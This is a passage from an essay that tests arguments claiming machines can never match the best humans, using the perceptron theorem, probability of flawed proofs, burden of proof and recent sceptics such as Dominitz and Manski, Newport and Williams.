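Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved limits on an early type of neural network. A perceptron adds up weighted pieces of evidence about a picture X and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold:

Σ aᵢφᵢ(X) > θ

Each φᵢ is a simple test that gives 1 or 0, aᵢ is its weight, and θ is the threshold. In one version, each test depends on only a small patch of the picture. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron of this kind can determine whether a picture is in one piece.

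Four pictures are enough to show it. Each has three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both strokes go to the same line, the remaining line is separate. If they go to different lines, all three lines are connected. The lines are so long that no patch contains both ends.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the picture with both strokes up scores 8, so the perceptron correctly outputs "no". Turning the left stroke down puts the picture in one piece, so this change must add more than 2 points, say 3. The same goes for the right stroke. Since no test covers both ends, turning both strokes down adds 3 + 3 = 6 points. The resulting picture is in two pieces, but it scores 14 and the perceptron outputs "yes". Other numbers lead to the same problem.

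The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to a network with one more layer. One unit in the extra layer can detect whether at least one stroke goes down, and another can detect whether both do. The network then outputs "yes" if the first unit is on and the second is off.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, writes that people took the book as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, though it had shown "something much less than this". He grants that the book misleadingly suggested that these simple networks were central to the approach. But its introduction says there is "little to say about all perceptrons in general", and it limits the result about connected pictures to perceptrons whose tests each look at a small patch or a limited number of points. By 1988 researchers had trained a network to tell whether two inputs differ, a task no single-layer network can do and the same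 pattern as the two strokes. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, so the broad reading of the book was wrong.

Papert also recalls that even after he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years, they sometimes needed years more to prove a hunch about them or find a serious flaw in it. A hunch about all possible machines would be much harder to settle.

### Five requirements

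These cases suggest that a proof that no machine can match people, or that none can be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, has to do five things:

1. State the tasks and the human standard in advance. If people may add a task to the list whenever a machine masters the old ones, no result can count against the claim.
2. Identify a barrier that stops machines but not brains. Turing's theorem limits both, so it doesn't put people ahead.
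3. Cover every method, including methods that nobody has invented. The conservation of energy does this for engines, while the theorems about perceptrons didn't do it for neural networks.
4. Prove that the mathematical objects in the argument correspond to real minds and real tasks. For the halting problem this is easy, because the theorem is about programs and so is the conclusion.
5. Avoid implying that people or machines can't do something that they already do. The satire about supersized machines applies this test to popular arguments by turning them into proofs that ships can't be larger than people.

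*Impossibility Results in AI* catalogues dozens of impossibility theorems and finds that some are too specific or rely on hidden assumptions that limit their use. For example, it rates a proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable as less than rigorous and adds the question "definition of superhuman?"

The table applies the requirements to the five impossibility arguments.

| Argument | Fixed tasks and human standard | Stops machines but not brains | Covers every method | Proven link to real minds | Forbids nothing already done |
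|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds are too complex to model | Partly: the standard is a person, but sometimes a more reliable one than exists | No: nobody has explained how brains escape the limit | Not shown: the evidence is about known mathematics | No: matching people may not require a model of a brain | No, if machines really can't handle material absent from their training |
| A mind is infeasible to learn from data | Yes, though the task is to imitate people rather than to do well | No: children learn human behaviour too | No: only learning from samples of behaviour | No: the proof uses arbitrary data | No: Guerzhoy's brightness labels would be infeasible to learn too |
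| Human understanding is not computable | Partly: the standard is an ideal mathematician | No: people can't be certain of their own consistency either | No: only programs that never withdraw a result | No: real mathematicians couldn't be sure of the crucial sentence | Yes |
| No single mind can be best at everything | No: the theorem averages over all conceivable problems | No: the same average applies to people | Yes | No: real problems have patterns | No: people couldn't be generally better than lizards |
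| A machine must lose the centipede game | Yes | Only by assumption: the human may read the machine's strategy but not the reverse | Yes, if the machine's strategy is open | No: no real person finds the best response in every game | Yes |

The requirements take for granted that the proof itself is valid, which Ismail's first version wasn't.

None of the arguments establishes a barrier that stops machines but not brains. Penrose comes closest to proposing one, because he names a physical process that brains might use and ordinary computers can't. Even if physicists confirmed it, proponents of impossibility would still have to show that it helps people with some task, and that no artificial device could use it. The last step looks especially hard because people can already grow neurons in a dish, and a device built from them could use whatever process takes place in living neurons.

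Covering every method is also harder than it looks. Landgrebe and Smith say that people rely on unconscious practical intelligence, and that nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. That might be true of written text, but a robot can produce its own data by trying to tie a shoelace and seeing what happens, which is roughly how a child learns. To justify "ever", they would have to rule out this method too.

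### How much confidence a possibly flawed argument can give

Suppose somebody publishes an argument that leaves only a one-in-a-billion chance of a machine that is at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why readers shouldn't simply adopt that number. It is the chance of the outcome if the argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. The overall chance is

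P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 30% chance of such a machine if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The total is about 0.3%, or three million times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a proof that the machine is impossible would leave the same 0.3% if it had the same chance of being flawed.

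A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. The chance should be far higher for an argument with known, unanswered objections. If it is 50% and the other numbers stay the same, the total is 15%.

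Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. The main problem was the background theory, not his arithmetic, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity generates heat inside the Earth. An argument from the limits of present-day mathematics has a similar weakness, since it too may leave out something not yet discovered.

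Computers can almost eliminate mistakes in the calculations. *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem* (Boyer and Moore, 1982) describes how a program checked every step of a proof of Turing's result. But checking can't establish that a theorem applies to human minds. Suppose the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the calculations 99.9%. The chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.999, or about 89.0%. Perfect checking would raise it only to 89.1%. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem has this kind of weakness, because the main objection to it concerns its link with human behaviour.

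Several arguments for the same conclusion can justify more confidence than one if their flaws are independent. If two such arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is only a 1% chance that both are. But none of the arguments against human-level machines explains why the limit doesn't apply to brains, so adding another with the same gap doesn't help much.

A sceptic could combine these arguments, since van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation, while Lucas and Penrose deny it. The sceptic would then argue that either thinking is computation and nobody can feasibly learn it from data, or it isn't and no computer can do it. This would cover every case if both halves were sound, but each half still has its original problems. Even if thinking isn't computation, a computer might do the same tasks in another way.

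### What the other side would have to show

The same arithmetic applies to someone who says that such a machine is certainly possible. If their argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and there is a 70% chance that the machine is possible even if the argument is flawed, they are entitled to about 99.7% confidence.

Anyone who claims strict impossibility also has to say which kind of machine they think is impossible. Building a machine that matches a typical person at most tasks would show that such a machine is possible, but no finite series of tests could show that a machine is at least as good as the best human at every task, because the list of tasks is endless.

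A fairly direct argument from physics supports the stronger claim. Consider a fixed list of tasks that don't depend on who performs them. Suppose engineers could emulate the best person at each task and put all the emulations into a single machine with a record of who is best at what. On average, the machine would do as well as the best human at every task. If it ran faster than a brain, it would do better at some of them, so it would weakly dominate everyone. With an endless list, the machine could contain an emulation of every living person, but its record might not show which one to use for a new kind of task.

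So people who accept that a machine could match any given person have little reason to deny that one could match all of them on a fixed list of tasks. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine can emulate a brain closely enough, for which there is good evidence but no proof. This seems to justify calling such a machine very probably possible in principle, but not certainly possible.

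Claiming that people will manage to build such a machine goes further than claiming that one is possible. Nobody can be certain that they will, because nobody has a method that is sure to work. Landgrebe and Smith are right that even if simulation is possible in principle, people might never obtain the model it requires.

### Who has the burden of proof

The lack of a proof that machines can match people is not evidence that they can't, and the failures of the impossibility arguments don't prove that they can. Yet each side sometimes argues as if it wins unless the other proves its case. A person who makes neither claim doesn't have to prove anything.

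The claim that no machine will ever be better than the best human at every cognitive task covers every design and every future century, and a single machine would refute it, so it needs more support than the claim that no machine will do so this decade. The claim that brains can do something no other physical system can do also needs a specific reason, because brains are made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. A prediction that a company will build such a machine within five years needs a different kind of evidence, about methods, costs and progress so far.

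Partial success counts as evidence even when it isn't proof. Papert finds it hard to respect the critics who complained after the Wright brothers' first flight that a short hop on a beach didn't prove useful air travel was feasible. The critics were right that it wasn't proof, but the flight should have made them less confident.

How much proof people should ask for also depends on what they will do with the answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 had no large statistical trials behind them either. To the objection that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely, the paper replies that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. An argument that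 leaves a 0.3% chance of superintelligence may therefore be good enough for a bet between friends but not for a government deciding to ignore the subject.

### Scepticism that claims less

Many sceptics don't say that anything is impossible, so their claims are much easier to defend. A possible flaw in the argument also matters less to these weaker claims. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives some machine a 10% chance of being built. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the machine's chance would then be 30%, the overall chance rises only to 10.2%.

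The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make a claim about one kind of task in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, which they first circulated in September 2025. The task is drawing conclusions when some of the data are missing. In a May 2024 election poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If p is the support among respondents and r is the response rate, then without any assumption about everyone else, all that follows is

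p·r ≤ total support ≤ p·r + (1 − r)

In this poll, that means support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. Polling more people wouldn't narrow the range unless a larger share of them responded.

After adjusting for characteristics such as age, pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond are like those who do. This assumption gives a precise estimate, but it is doubtful. The weaker assumption that support in the two groups differs by at most ten points gives a range of about 44.5% to 64.3%. Choosing assumptions that are both believable and useful takes skill, and Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the current type of AI will become better at it than people. They note that machine-learning researchers mostly fill gaps in their data by assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones.

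To defend this, they need to consider only one kind of task and one kind of machine, not unknown methods. They say it would be "foolhardy" to rule out a new form of intelligence that finds a better approach. Their evidence is still somewhat indirect. The way researchers fill gaps in data sets doesn't show which assumptions a language model would suggest for this poll. An experiment could compare its suggestions with those of economists. Neither people nor machines can work out the missing answers from the poll alone, so the most a sceptic could show here is that people choose better assumptions, or that the best a machine can do is tie.

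The computer scientist Cal Newport is more confident in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. It takes very little proof to say that nobody knows how, and this is fair, since no one has a method that is sure to work. His claim about larger language models requires evidence that their progress will level off, but not an argument about every possible machine.

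Newport's further claim, that OpenAI and Anthropic are not able to create superintelligence, is harder to defend. Both companies expect their models to help invent better ones, so he would have to show that this process won't lead to the missing ideas. He dismisses the prospect as a "rhetorical crutch". Two months later, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Newport now needs a reason to expect the process to stop short of superintelligence, though METR's findings don't show that it will get there.

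In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He rejects the idea that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could have. But he doubts that within a few years AI will automate AI research, far surpass people at virtually every cognitive task and then transform the world very quickly. One of his reasons is that changes this large and fast are rare, so predicting one requires unusually strong evidence.

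This kind of sceptic can accept every premise of the argument from physics and only has to show that progress will be slower or more uneven than enthusiasts expect. Williams cites measurements of the length of software task at which AI systems fail half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If it is one working day now, in three years it would be about 35 working days at the slower rate, and 512 if it doubled every four months. A sceptic about speed could therefore be right if progress merely returned to its earlier pace.

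Doubts about how quickly AI will progress have a mixed record too. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven skill gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for his position and that his opponents may be right.
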